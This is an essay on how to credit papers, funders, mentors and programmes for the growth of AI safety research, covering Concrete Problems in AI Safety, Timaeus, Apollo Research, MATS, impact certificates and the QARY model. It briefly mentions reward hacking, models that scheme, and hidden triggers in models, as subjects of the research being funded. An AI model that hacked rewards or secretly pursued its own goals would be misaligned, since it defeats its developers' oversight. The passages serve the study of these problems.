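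The timing of the rise in safety papers doesn't separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from that of an influential safety paper. Research takes a while to appear after an event that prompts it. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) dates the first publication of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, to January 2020 and reports that related publications began to rise significantly around September 2021. A similar delay after ChatGPT's release would put the rise in safety papers in 2024, when it occurred, but an influential safety paper from 2022 would have had its effect at about the same time.

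The subjects of the papers are more informative. Silva and Oduro report that work on attacking, defending and restraining models, much of it on chat models, grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. That is a rise from about 6 papers to about 770, which accounts for roughly 60% of the total increase. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal agent would reason and pursue goals, does not need chatbots, and it went from about 6 papers to about 8. If safety ideas alone had been attracting people, this theoretical work should have grown more, although some of it appears on forums and not at conferences. Interpretability grew by an amount between the two, from about 19 papers to about 420.

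The number of people who could take up safety research was also growing quickly. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that the number of authors posting computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) identified 918,862 changes of subfield by computer scientists between 1990 and 2025, of which 54% were moves into AI. Some of these people would have taken up safety research regardless of what earlier safety researchers had published.

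Chatbots were still not a purely outside cause of the field's growth, because companies built them with training on human feedback, which alignment researchers had helped to develop. Part of the chatbots' effect on recruitment may therefore trace back to alignment research, as may part of any harm they have done.

### How to test a single paper

A total for the whole field doesn't show how much one paper contributed. To test a single paper's effect, an evaluator could use the method Jin and colleagues applied to prizes, with the paper's publication in place of the award.

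The evaluator should choose the paper before looking at what happened to its topic. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) searched 36,113 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, for papers that changed the direction of research. Huang defined a "topic initiator" as a paper whose topic at least doubled its share of the conference in the following years. The topics of the 3,063 topic initiators grew 7.55 times as fast as those of comparison papers, but part of this result follows from the definition. The definition also depends only on a paper's topic and year, so every paper on the same topic in the same year gets the same label, and the label can't show which of them, if any, caused the growth.

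The comparison papers should be of the same kind and from the same year, with similarly established authors and topics that had been growing at a similar rate beforehand. *Twin Papers* (Sato, Yamada and Kashima, 2022) treats two papers that cite each other as twins, since such papers tend to be parallel work from similar communities. Twins would be a poor choice for measuring recruitment, because a newcomer to their shared topic may have read both.

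Matching papers on how promising experts thought they were would help with some of the foresight problem. Reviewers' scores seem the obvious measure of promise, but at ICLR, Huang found almost no correlation between those scores and a measure of how far a paper later redirected research.

The evaluator would then list everyone whose first safety paper came out in the next few years and note who cited the paper under study. A citation is weak evidence of recruitment. Newcomers often cite a standard reference that they read only after choosing their topic, and someone who joined because of the paper but went into policy may never publish. People have also usually published before their first safety paper. Li and colleagues found that about three quarters of the people who posted their first computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had published elsewhere before. The evaluator therefore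 needs each newcomer's full publication history to tell beginners from researchers who have left another subject.

Many of the newcomers will soon stop publishing. More than half of those who posted a computer science paper on arXiv in 2021 posted none in 2025. Li and colleagues followed first-time computer science authors for three years and found that those who wrote their first paper with an experienced co-author were 19 percentage points more likely to publish again than those in teams made up only of newcomers. A recruit may therefore stay as much because of a supervisor as because of the paper that first interested them.

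The last step is to estimate how many people would have come anyway. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Topic of the paper | Average comparison topic |
|---|---|---|
| New authors in the three years before publication | 60 | 60 |
| New authors in the three years after | 300 | 240 |
| Of these, still publishing three years later | 150 | 120 |

Suppose 120 of the 300 new authors cited the paper. The comparison topics also grew fourfold, and at that rate 240 people would have joined without the paper. It should therefore be credited with 60 extra recruits, not all 120, and 30 of those 60 stayed. The paper deserves much less credit for those 30 if they would otherwise have joined a year or so later.

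The estimate of extra recruits is sensitive to small changes in the comparison topics. If they had attracted 270 newcomers on average, the estimate would fall from 60 to 30, and at 300 it would be zero. A clear lead could also be due to luck. Even if the paper had no effect, its topic would come first about one time in six with five comparison topics, and one time in twenty with 19. A study of one paper has only one topic, so it can't average out luck as Jin and colleagues could with thousands of topics.

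### The case of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

A natural candidate for this test is a paper from 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete problems in AI safety*, set out five practical research problems about accidents with AI systems:

- avoiding harmful side effects
- preventing reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted
- supervising a system when checking its work is expensive
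- letting a system explore safely while it learns
- keeping it reliable in situations unlike its training data

Roytburg and Miller describe *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as the step that turned philosophical concerns about AI into a technical agenda. The paper gave newcomers the kind of well-defined questions that Zabel thought would draw people into a field. An undated commentary with the same title lists 3,661 Google Scholar citations for the paper.

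No known study measures how many people the paper brought into the field, and the nearest research measures other outcomes. *CausalCite* (Kumar, Jin and colleagues, 2023) estimates what would have happened to a paper's follow-up studies without the original paper. It matches each follow-up study with up to ten papers from the same year on similar subjects that do not build on the original, then compares their citations with those of the follow-up study. This method assumes that the follow-up study would have existed anyway, whereas the main uncertainty for recruitment is whether its authors would have worked on safety at all. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* compares a group linked to one result, AlphaFold, with a control group, but it measures how often people worked with computer scientists.

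Testing the effect of *Concrete Problems* on the field's growth would be difficult. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, dates the faster growth in safety publications from 2016, the year *Concrete Problems* came out. But the review assumes that the spread of deep learning was part of the cause, and Russell's research centre at Berkeley opened in the same year. Comparison papers would also be scarce, because Kumar and colleagues' method excludes any paper that builds on the original, even indirectly. *Concrete Problems* has thousands of citations, so this could exclude much of the safety literature.

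Publication data also can't easily separate the paper's effect on the field's growth from its authors' effect. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, and two of the co-authors, Christiano and Olah, became leading alignment researchers. Each of them would probably have drawn people into the field without the paper.

An evaluator could avoid some of these difficulties by comparing the five problems with safety problems that the paper did not list, since both groups would have benefited from deep learning and from the authors' fame. Silva and Oduro's counts for 2020 to 2025 allow a rough comparison, with 761 papers on interpretability, which was not one of the five, and 113 on scalable oversight, which was. This is some evidence that the list did not decide where newcomers went, although interpretability is also an unusually easy topic to start on. Silva and Oduro's definition also leaves out much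 of the work on safe exploration and unfamiliar situations that the paper called for. A fairer test would be to count papers and new authors for all five problems, starting several years before 2016.

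## Case histories of organizations with several claimants

Credit is easier to trace for organizations than for papers, because grants have dates and amounts and founders can usually name the people who helped them. For Timaeus, Apollo Research and MATS, the evidence is good enough to list the main claimants, and one funder has calculated a return on its early grants to Timaeus and Apollo Research.

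### Timaeus

In 2023, a small team wanted to spend six months testing developmental interpretability, a research agenda for studying how structure forms inside a neural network during training. The team applied to Manifund, a charity that gives experts budgets to pass on to projects they choose. Four of these "regrantors", Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch, gave the team a total of $143,200. The team launched Timaeus in October, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 later that autumn. In 2025, Coefficient Giving made two grants to Timaeus worth $3.5 million.

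Timaeus announced in June 2026 that it was merging into Resolution, a new nonprofit that wants theoretical as well as experimental grounds for trusting advanced AI. The next month, Resolution announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026).

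In *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), Manifund works out what the 2023 donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup:

1. Timaeus gets credit for 20% of Resolution's $160 million, which is $32 million.
2. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, and $32 million is 53 times that.
3. The regrantors' stake of about $143,000 has therefore grown to $7.6 million.

That is more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting programme had budgeted in total, so Manifund concludes that this one regrant would pay for all the others.

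The 20% is a judgement about people. Manifund reckons that roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It then cuts Timaeus's share because much of the credit may belong to Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and calls the result conservative. Resolution lists seven founders, four of them from Timaeus, so a headcount would give a share above half. But Irving helped to establish training on human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind, and the funder may have cared about his record far more than about the headcount. The answer changes in proportion to the share:

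| Share of the grant credited to Timaeus | Return on 2023 donations | Value of the regrantors' stake | Value if only $108 million counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 times | $1.9 million | $1.3 million |
| 20% | 53 times | $7.6 million | $5.2 million |
| 50% | 133 times | $19.1 million | $12.9 million |

The last column is there because Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* splits the grant into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The regrantors' stake covers Manifund's whole regranting budget only if Timaeus deserves credit for at least 14% of the full grant, or just over 20% of the base.

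Manifund says it assumes that all donations in one year form a single funding round and that Timaeus sold the same amount of "impact equity", an imaginary share in the good it does, every year. The first assumption probably understates Manifund's return, since an investor who came in months before the Survival and Flourishing Fund would have paid a lower price. The second raises the return compared with an investment in an ordinary startup, which dilutes old shares by issuing new ones in each round. If Timaeus had sold new shares worth a fifth of itself every year from 2023 to 2026, the return would drop from 53 times to 27 times and the stake would drop to $3.9 million.

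The larger problem is that the $32 million is a cost, the amount Coefficient Giving has agreed to spend. The world gains from it only if Resolution's research makes AI safer, and Resolution describes its research directions as bets, "all of which could fail". The grant does show that a well-informed funder expects the work to be worth the money. A startup's valuation is also a forecast, but it puts a price on a stake that the early investor owns and can sell, whereas the 2023 donors own no part of Resolution.

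The claimants could not share the $32 million, because Manifund attributes all of it to the 2023 donors and none to the researchers or to anyone who gave money in 2024 and 2025. Manifund values the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $455,000 at $24.3 million.

Some of the growth had little to do with Timaeus. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). A grantee that only kept its share of that budget would have received 3.4 times as much money in 2025, and so would have looked more successful. Resolution gives two reasons for expanding now, neither of which Timaeus caused: AI models have begun to make progress on theory, and safety funding is growing.

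The $32 million might also have paid for similar work elsewhere. If Coefficient Giving would otherwise have spent it on alignment research three quarters as valuable, the gain is worth $8 million, and the return falls to 13 times even at a 20% share. If the other research would have been just as valuable, the return is zero. Resolution also concedes that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting people whom other new organizations need.

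Manifund chose this example after it had succeeded, and notes that Timaeus could be the best AI safety grant of 2023 on this measure because Resolution's grant is much bigger than most. Manifund defended its approach in a later appeal for donations by saying that giving is "hits-based", meaning that a few great successes make up for the rest. That is a fair way to run a fund, but a donor deciding whether to support the fund needs to know the return on all its grants. If every other regrant achieved nothing, $7.6 million from a budget of $5.2 million would be a return of 1.5 times.

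### What the regrant changed

Manifund had earlier made a more modest claim. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, thought it "probable" that Timaeus would have found its other funding anyway, and credited the regrant with getting the organization started several months sooner and with more financial security. The team's Manifund application supports this, since it mentions that the team had already sent similar requests to two other funders, Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

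Jesse Hoogland, who led Timaeus, said the regrant also helped by being public, because other funders could see who was backing the work and why. He was "pretty sure" that this played a significant part in later grants. Manifund thinks that comments from Hubinger and Kidd probably helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If so, part of the regrant's effect came from the two men's reputations rather than the money. Nobody has publicly asked the Fund whether it would have given less without their comments. Its answer would be better evidence than the opinion of either the donor or the recipient.

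Several others could claim part of Timaeus:

- Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, first proposed the research agenda and later left a tenured post to pursue it.
- Hoogland and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel introduced the underlying mathematics to alignment researchers.
- Murfet's colleagues in Melbourne helped to write the early papers, two of which were mostly or entirely complete before Timaeus launched.
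- MATS had brought Hoogland together with Hubinger, who was his mentor there.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, the UK AI Security Institute and other funders paid for later work.

Hubinger could therefore claim credit as a mentor, a donor and a reference. Richardson considers Hubinger's knowledge of Hoogland the best argument for regranting, because an expert can act on private information that ordinary donors lack. But an evaluator who credits MATS, Hubinger and Manifund separately may be counting the relationship between Hubinger and Hoogland three times.

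In the 2023 application, the founders claimed that the agenda and its impact "would not exist without us". Later events complicate that claim. In 2024, the team asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 for four projects and got $80,680. Hoogland's closing report of August 2026, on the page for Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, describes what became of them. The team never did one of the projects, although it studied related questions. It did not build the detector it had planned for hidden triggers in models, but somebody else independently succeeded with a similar project. In a third project, other researchers arrived at some of the key ideas on their own, which reduced the value of finishing it. The fourth led to a position paper and to applied work that continues.

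At least some of this research would have happened without Timaeus, though perhaps later or in a different form. Timaeus also had indirect effects. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organization FAR.AI, gave it some credit for popularizing the study of how networks change during training, and pointed to a team at another organization that had taken up similar work. Gleave disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that its founder rented space from FAR.AI, and warned that he had not evaluated the research in depth.

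Manifund advises giving early and fast, and the history of Timaeus supports that advice better than it supports the figure of 53. Manifund cites a forecast that the leading AI company will be three months ahead of its rivals when AI research becomes fully automated, and infers that starting a safety project three months earlier is very valuable. The inference is weak, because a company's lead in some future year doesn't show how much three extra months were worth in 2023. Still, Hoogland could observe a head start of a few months, and an evaluator could value it in research-years without deciding who deserves credit for Resolution.

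### Apollo Research

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, gave a long account of his influences in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Hobbhahn's website lists further programmes, and he praises his university in Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*. Together with the funders' records, these give the following claimants:

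| Claimant | Contribution | Hobbhahn's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, and whoever handed over the book | *Superintelligence*, in Hobbhahn's first week at university in 2015 | Part of the story, but not among the influences he called most important |
| University of Tübingen | Degrees in computer science, cognitive science and machine learning | By far the best place in Germany to learn about AI |
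| People already concerned about AI safety | Example and encouragement | Important in the early days |
| Long-Term Future Fund | A stipend of $30,103 in 2022 for research alongside his doctorate | "Super important", because it left no excuse |
| MATS | Time to develop an agenda, run experiments and find the first staff | Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist" without it |
| Evan Hubinger | Mentoring at MATS, then a regrant | Supportive and helpful |
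| Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $2 million | Philanthropic money let the team try |
| Manifund's regrantors | $335,000 in late 2023 | Not named separately |

He also took part in reading groups and a research camp and received a grant from Emergent Ventures. The table shows how much credit can depend on the question asked. Someone tracing events back to the beginning would start with *Superintelligence*, and someone asking what Apollo could not have done without would pick MATS. The Long-Term Future Fund's team lists Apollo's founding among the outcomes of its stipend on a page titled *Marius Hobbhahn*, now on the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's site. Apollo's founding did follow the stipend, but that doesn't establish whether Hobbhahn would have joined MATS without the stipend.

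Manifund (2026) estimates a roughly tenfold return on its own grant to Apollo. Apollo, then a nonprofit, became a company in January 2026, and Manifund guesses it raised about $20 million from its first investors, roughly ten times what it had raised by 2023. Manifund calls this success less exciting than some of its others because other funders had already given $2 million.

A grant that followed $2 million in other funding is unlikely to have decided whether Apollo would exist, though it may have allowed the team to hire sooner. The reasons that one regrantor, Tristan Hume, gave at the time bear more closely on the grant's value. According to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, Hume thought that the founders' earlier work had contributed significantly to research at Anthropic, and that an organization in London could hire talented people who would struggle to get an American visa.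 If those people would otherwise have had no job in the field, Apollo added more research than an equally good employer in California would have.

The investors' money is an even worse measure of good done than Resolution's grant. Apollo Research says it raised the money to develop its products, which include software that monitors coding agents. Investors may have paid for the profits they expect from that software, whether or not it improves safety. And if the method is sound for Manifund, it is also sound for other early contributors. It would credit the Long-Term Future Fund's $30,103 with more than 600 times its value, and the purchase of the copy of *Superintelligence* with an even higher multiple. The method favors contributions for being early and small, and doesn't account for what would have happened without them.

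Apollo does have a record of direct effects. Its test results appear in the safety reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with models from o1 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*. How often those results changed a release decision is harder to determine, but it would be a much better measure of Apollo's impact than the size of an investment round.

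As part of the conversion, Apollo hired an outside firm to value its intellectual property, and the nonprofit received fair market value for it, according to Luthien, an organization making the same change. The nonprofit owned the work, so neither MATS nor the Long-Term Future Fund had any legal claim to a share of the payment, however necessary they had been.

### MATS

MATS has a claim to credit for both of the other organizations, so whoever made MATS possible has one too. Coefficient Giving says it made its first grant to MATS, of $250,000, in 2019. MATS was then a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who thought software engineers needed a summer programme to prepare them for careers in AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows and was run without permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each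 and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

The students came up with the idea and ran the programme alongside their degrees. The funder provided the money, and alignment researchers provided the mentoring, which is the main reason fellows come. A fourth group, which is easy to overlook because it arrived later, turned the small programme into a large one. Kidd took part in the pilot, sent one of the organizers a document on how he would improve it, and has led MATS with Christian Smith since late 2022.

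The strength of each claim depends partly on how replaceable the claimant was. Berger writes that very few philanthropists took AI risk seriously at the time, so the students might not have found the money elsewhere. He also writes that a shortage of talent and strategic clarity held the funder back at first. This suggests people with a workable plan were scarcer than money, which strengthens the students' claim. The programme needed some mentors but probably not any particular one, so each mentor has a weak claim, even though MATS would have been nearly worthless without them as a group.

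If the students, the mentors as a group and the funder were all necessary, the Shapley value gives each a third of the credit for the first cohort. If a second funder had been ready to pay, the first funder's share falls to a twelfth and the students and the mentors get five twelfths each. The split therefore depends on whether another donor would have stepped in, and Berger says only in general terms that there were few. He is more definite about a malaria vaccine whose trials his organization helped to fund. In a footnote, he writes that Katharine Collins, who co-invented the vaccine as a graduate student and now works for the funder, deserves "a lot more of the credit" than the later funding does. He doesn't rank those with a claim to credit for MATS, though he discloses that his wife works there.

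Berger uses MATS to illustrate that "early bets compound". As with Timaeus, he chose the example after it had succeeded. He acknowledges that many of the funder's most important grantees did not look promising at first, which makes the early decision more impressive but also suggests that luck played a large part. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research drew a similar lesson for people choosing jobs, telling Bergal that any rule of thumb that would have kept them away from MATS in its early days looks bad in hindsight. A proper test would compare MATS with other student projects that looked similar in 2019, including those that have since been forgotten.

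Manifund holds that the first donation to MATS was worth orders of magnitude more than an extra donation today. This is plausible if the programme would have failed without the money. Manifund advises donors who admire MATS to look for whoever spotted it early.

Coefficient Giving paid for the start of MATS. Hoogland and Hobbhahn both went through MATS, Hoogland's organization merged into Resolution, and Coefficient Giving then gave Resolution $160 million. If early funders are credited with later grants, Coefficient Giving can report its 2026 spending as a return on its 2019 spending. It could raise that return by spending more, whether or not the research was any good.

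### Impact certificates and retroactive funding

All these claimants can overstate their share of the credit because they never have to reconcile their claims with one another. An impact certificate is meant to make them do so. Whoever carries out a project issues a certificate that represents all the credit for it, and can sell parts of the certificate to investors who pay for the work. Once the results are visible, a funder who values them buys the certificate. This is called retroactive funding, because the funder pays for results instead of plans. Investors make money by spotting good projects before the funder does. Paul Christiano and Ethereum cryptocurrency platform co-founder Vitalik Buterin have both proposed schemes of this kind.

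Suppose Timaeus had issued a certificate for its first research project, with the researchers keeping 70%, the regrantors paying their $143,200 for 10% and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paying its $455,000 for 20%. In 2026, a funder decides the results are worth $2 million and pays that amount for them. The researchers get $1.4 million. The regrantors get $200,000, about 1.4 times what they paid, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gets $400,000, which is $55,000 less than it paid. Nobody can claim $7.6 million, because the shares add up to 100% of what the buyer paid.

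The certificate settles only the claims of those who took part in the negotiation. MATS and Bostrom would have no share in Apollo's certificate unless the founders chose to give them one, and by the time the founders issued it, they would already have had MATS's training and read Bostrom's book. The shares also reflect bargaining power. A founder with five willing investors can sell 10% of the certificate for the same amount that a desperate founder could raise only by selling half. There is some justification for this, since an investor whom others could replace has made less difference, but it also favours people who are good at negotiating.

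Harm is a more serious problem, because a certificate's price can't fall below zero. A project with an even chance of doing $1 million of good or $3 million of harm does $1 million of harm on average. Yet an investor should be willing to pay up to $500,000 for its certificate, since the worst outcome for the investor is that nobody buys it. Alignment research carries this risk. In its 2023 application, Timaeus warned that its work could inadvertently help make AI systems more powerful, and set aside money for a fellowship to study that danger. A retroactive funder would have to refuse to reward projects that were bad bets but turned out well, and investors would have to believe in advance that it would refuse.

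Manifund began as an attempt to make such a market work. Its first trial, with Scott Alexander, was a round of small grants for forecasting projects in which investors bought shares at the start and funders would pay for results at the end. After the first purchases, Manifund had nothing to do for six months while the grantees worked. During that time, a donor offered money for ordinary regranting, which became Manifund's main business in mid-2023. The regrants to Timaeus and Apollo came from the programme that had displaced the market, so no certificate exists for either.

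A few small retroactive or equity-like payments followed. In the summer of 2023, Manifund retroactively paid $10,000 to someone who had helped start VaccinateCA, a project that phoned pharmacies to find Covid vaccines, and it structured a $40,000 grant to a dental startup as an investment. Manifund has since concluded that small trials are not worth the complication, because people with the judgement of a good early investor are scarce and agreeing on terms takes a lot of their time. When it proposed a session on the future of impact markets at a conference in 2026, nobody signed up, although Christiano and Alexander were among the speakers. Manifund still believes in the idea and now plans demonstrations with imaginary dollars. It also recommends the simpler route of setting up a company from the start, so that early backers own real shares. Apollo, which converted to a company later, gave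 its first investors shares but had already spent its donors' money.

A commenter on Manifund's post about Timaeus suggested that when a large funder supports a project, it should pay back any small funder that supported the project earlier. If a small fund gives a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later awards it $500,000, then $50,000 of the award would go to the small fund. The project would still have $500,000 to spend and could start earlier. The commenter thought this worthwhile if small funders are faster and achieve more per dollar. At present, small funders have a reason to hold back, which leads to a waiting game that Manifund calls "funder chicken". The same commenter recalled reading that grantmakers at the Survival and Flourishing Fund were less likely to support a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to do so.

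The Survival and Flourishing Fund already does something close to the proposal. It gives some people budgets for quick "speculation grants" and tops up those budgets when its main process later backs the same projects. Lightcone Commons, a newer scheme, seems likely to do something similar, though one participant thought it would by default repay these early funders without increasing their budgets.

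The size of the repayment determines what kind of project gets funded. If one in four of a small fund's choices later wins a large grant, and the fund gets back only what it spent on those, it recovers a quarter of its budget. To break even, it would need four times its money on each success. A fund that only gets its money back can survive only by backing projects that Coefficient Giving is almost certain to support. Those projects would start a few months sooner, as Timaeus did, but the fund would have little reason to back one that Coefficient Giving might overlook.

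## Impact estimates that include indirect effects

Later grants and investment rounds are poor measures of the research an organization has made possible. In July 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does safety research and helps the field grow, tried a different unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) uses QARYs to compare four student programmes with each other and with paying researchers directly.

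### The QARY model

One QARY is a full-time year of research (2,000 hours) by a scientist of average ability in the machine-learning community. The scientist works now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (the study of inputs designed to make a model fail). Work that differs in any of these ways counts for more or less than one QARY.

The expected number of QARYs from one participant is:

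QARYs per participant = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × k(t) dt

The integral adds up the participant's work over the 60 years after the programme starts. The letters stand for:

- s, a weight for the person's role (1 for a research scientist)
- a, research ability compared with the average
- h(t), the share of a full-time research year worked at time t
- r(t), the relevance of the topic
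- p(t), productivity compared with the person's peak
- d(t), a discount for work done later
- k(t), the chance that the person still works in AI

The modellers calculate this total once with the programme and once without it. They multiply the difference by the number of participants to get the programme's benefit, then divide by its cost in millions of dollars.

Their simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each student graduates in two years and has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who then works until year 60. Because of the programme, that scientist studies adversarial robustness, which has a relevance of 1, instead of something with a relevance of 0. Every other factor is 1, so each student produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The ten students produce 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

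The full model gave these results:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days for high-school students, with a scholarship) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars (a summer course for undergraduates) | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
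| Paying one research scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Paying one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The last two rows are hypothetical baselines in which the researcher studies trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The student group is also invented, but it is typical of several real groups.

These figures are now dated. The Center had already closed ML Safety Scholars when the estimates came out, and the field has grown a lot since. A March 2025 copy of the public code, Center for AI Safety's *AI safety cost-effectiveness*, has three commits (saved sets of changes) and no releases, and there seems to be no updated model. One reader asked whether the Center had changed its programmes because of the results or still relied on the approach, but the question has no public reply.

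### How the estimate for stipends changed

The modellers added their assumptions in stages and published the result of each. The figures are QARYs per $1 million:

| Assumptions included so far | Atlas | ML Safety Scholars | Student group | Stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs and number of participants | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Chance of a research career, and role | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
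| Ability and relevance of topic | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, staying in AI, and time | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

The first row uses the same 1.16 QARYs per participant as the simple example. At that rate, the stipends' 28 QARYs imply about 24 students at roughly $2,000 each. Atlas works out to about 110 students at $80,000 each, and this higher cost per student explains much of its poor result.

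For the second row, the modellers estimated each student's chances of pursuing safety research seriously, entering a leading PhD programme and getting a job at a strong research institution. They also weighted the roles, counting a professor as 10 research scientists and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1. This raised the estimate for stipends nearly fivefold.

Adjusting for ability and relevance raised the impact estimate another sevenfold. The model gives stipend recipients about average ability, so almost all of that increase comes from the modellers' view of which topics matter. The modellers acknowledge that two plausible views of relevance could lead to final estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000.

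In the last row, the stipends' figure falls by a factor of about 50, and much of that drop comes from the discount for time. The modellers treat research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today, so d(t) = 0.8ᵗ. In the simple example, this discount alone reduces a 58-year career to the equivalent of 2.9 years of present work, and the programme's total from 11.6 QARYs to 0.57. A career that starts in eight years is worth at most 0.75 years of present work, however long it lasts.

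The ranking of the programmes depends on the discount, although a funder might trust it more than the numbers because it is the same in every row. The student group comes first if the discount is very high, because it includes PhD students, who start producing research soon, and it ties for last if the discount is very low.

The modellers chose 20% based on an argument about indirect effects. They observed that new research topics often grow exponentially at first, so people who arrive early have an outsized influence on what follows. They guessed that mechanistic interpretability, which traces a network's internal mechanisms, would have 20% more researchers if it had started a year earlier. They also considered 30% plausible, and noted that some people would instead value later research more because it can use more advanced models.

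The discount therefore already accounts for the growth that early work causes. An evaluator who kept it and also added the recruits that each recruit brings in, compounding at 20% a year up to a fixed date, would count the advantage of starting early twice. To model growth explicitly, the evaluator should first remove growth from the discount, leaving only the other reasons for urgency, such as the possible arrival of dangerous AI within a few years.

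### What readers asked about the inputs

The model's estimate that a single scientist could produce 84 QARYs in a year does not include second-order effects such as mentoring, although one reader who wondered about the figure suggested that it might. A modeller confirmed that the figure comes from assuming a scientist with ten times the average ability who works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying the two gives 100, and small discounts for time and productivity reduce it to 84.

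The PhD student has the same advantages but counts as a tenth of a scientist, works at about half of peak productivity and spreads the work over five years. With the modeller's rounded inputs, this gives 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 × 0.5 = 12.5, where the last factor is the average discount for time. The published figure is 8.7. Another reply defended the low weight for PhD students, arguing that few of them become research scientists and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations.

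The comparison between the programmes and direct funding depends on the assumption about ability. If the baseline scientist had average ability, the return on paying that scientist would fall from 170 QARYs per $1 million to 17, and the student group's return would appear eight times as high instead of slightly lower. A reader who examined the code found every ability setting equal to 1 and asked where the tenfold advantage came from. No one has publicly answered that question either.

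A commenter asked which inputs came from surveys and other evidence and which were the Center's own opinions. The post answers only in general terms, describing most assumptions as second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought" and then adjusted for consistency. Atlas's organizers were too busy to check the assumptions about Atlas, so the modellers tried to err towards optimism where they were unsure. In a separate test, the modellers varied costs, job prospects and role weights, and only the role weights changed any programme's result by a factor of three or more. But the test left out relevance and the time discount, the inputs that matter most.

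### Effects missing from the QARY model

The model covers only technical safety research, so a student who goes into policy adds nothing to its estimates. The modellers say it may also miss thresholds, diffuse effects and interactions between programmes. Suppose a student needed both the student group and the stipend to become a researcher. Each programme's estimate would include the student's whole career, so the two programmes' benefits can't safely be added together.

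A more important omission for crediting research is that the baselines count no benefits after the funding stops. In the model, nobody reads the scientist's results and decides to join the field, so it compares careers changed by a programme with research that changes no careers. To match the stipends dollar for dollar, the scientist's year would need to produce 86 more QARYs through other people, equivalent to about 120 stipends at the model's estimate of about 0.7 QARYs each. Few papers could do that, but the gap would be much smaller for a scientist whose work drew in a few people of similar ability.

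The comparison also counts the cost of employing the scientist in the baseline but leaves the former students' later salaries out of the stipend programme's cost. In the simple example, the ten students would on average do 11.6 years of research in total. At the baseline's $500,000 a year, that research would cost $5.8 million, or 29 times the programme's budget. If safety funders had to pay for all of it, the programme would produce 1.9 QARYs per $1 million instead of 58. Leaving salaries out makes more sense if universities and companies would have employed the same people anyway to work on other topics.

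### How charities share a donor

Organizations that raise money for charity face similar problems but have better data, because they can compare what donors say with records of what they gave. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimated that Giving What We Can caused $6 of donations to highly effective charities for every dollar it spent, down from $30 in the previous evaluation. Most of the drop came from higher costs and slower growth in pledges, but changes of method also contributed. On deliberately sceptical assumptions, the new estimate was $0.90.

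Most of this impact comes from people who pledge 10% of their income. Whitfield estimated that an average pledger gives $100,000 before retiring, but credited Giving What We Can with only $15,000 of it. Whitfield excluded the rest because some donations are made far in the future, some go to less effective charities, and many would have happened anyway.

The evaluation gives Giving What We Can no credit for a donor who took the pledge but would have given the same without it. But it credits Giving What We Can with the whole donation if the donor would have given nothing had either Giving What We Can or the charity evaluator GiveWell not existed. Whitfield acknowledges that some readers will want the two organizations' shares of the credit to add up to 100%. Whitfield replies that, since GiveWell exists, Giving What We Can's incentive to work with this donor should reflect the full donation.

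That reply is right for an organization deciding how to spend its own time, but a funder who supports both organizations and adds up their reports would count the donation twice, as with Savoie's four charities. Anyone who publishes an estimate should therefore state which decision it is for.

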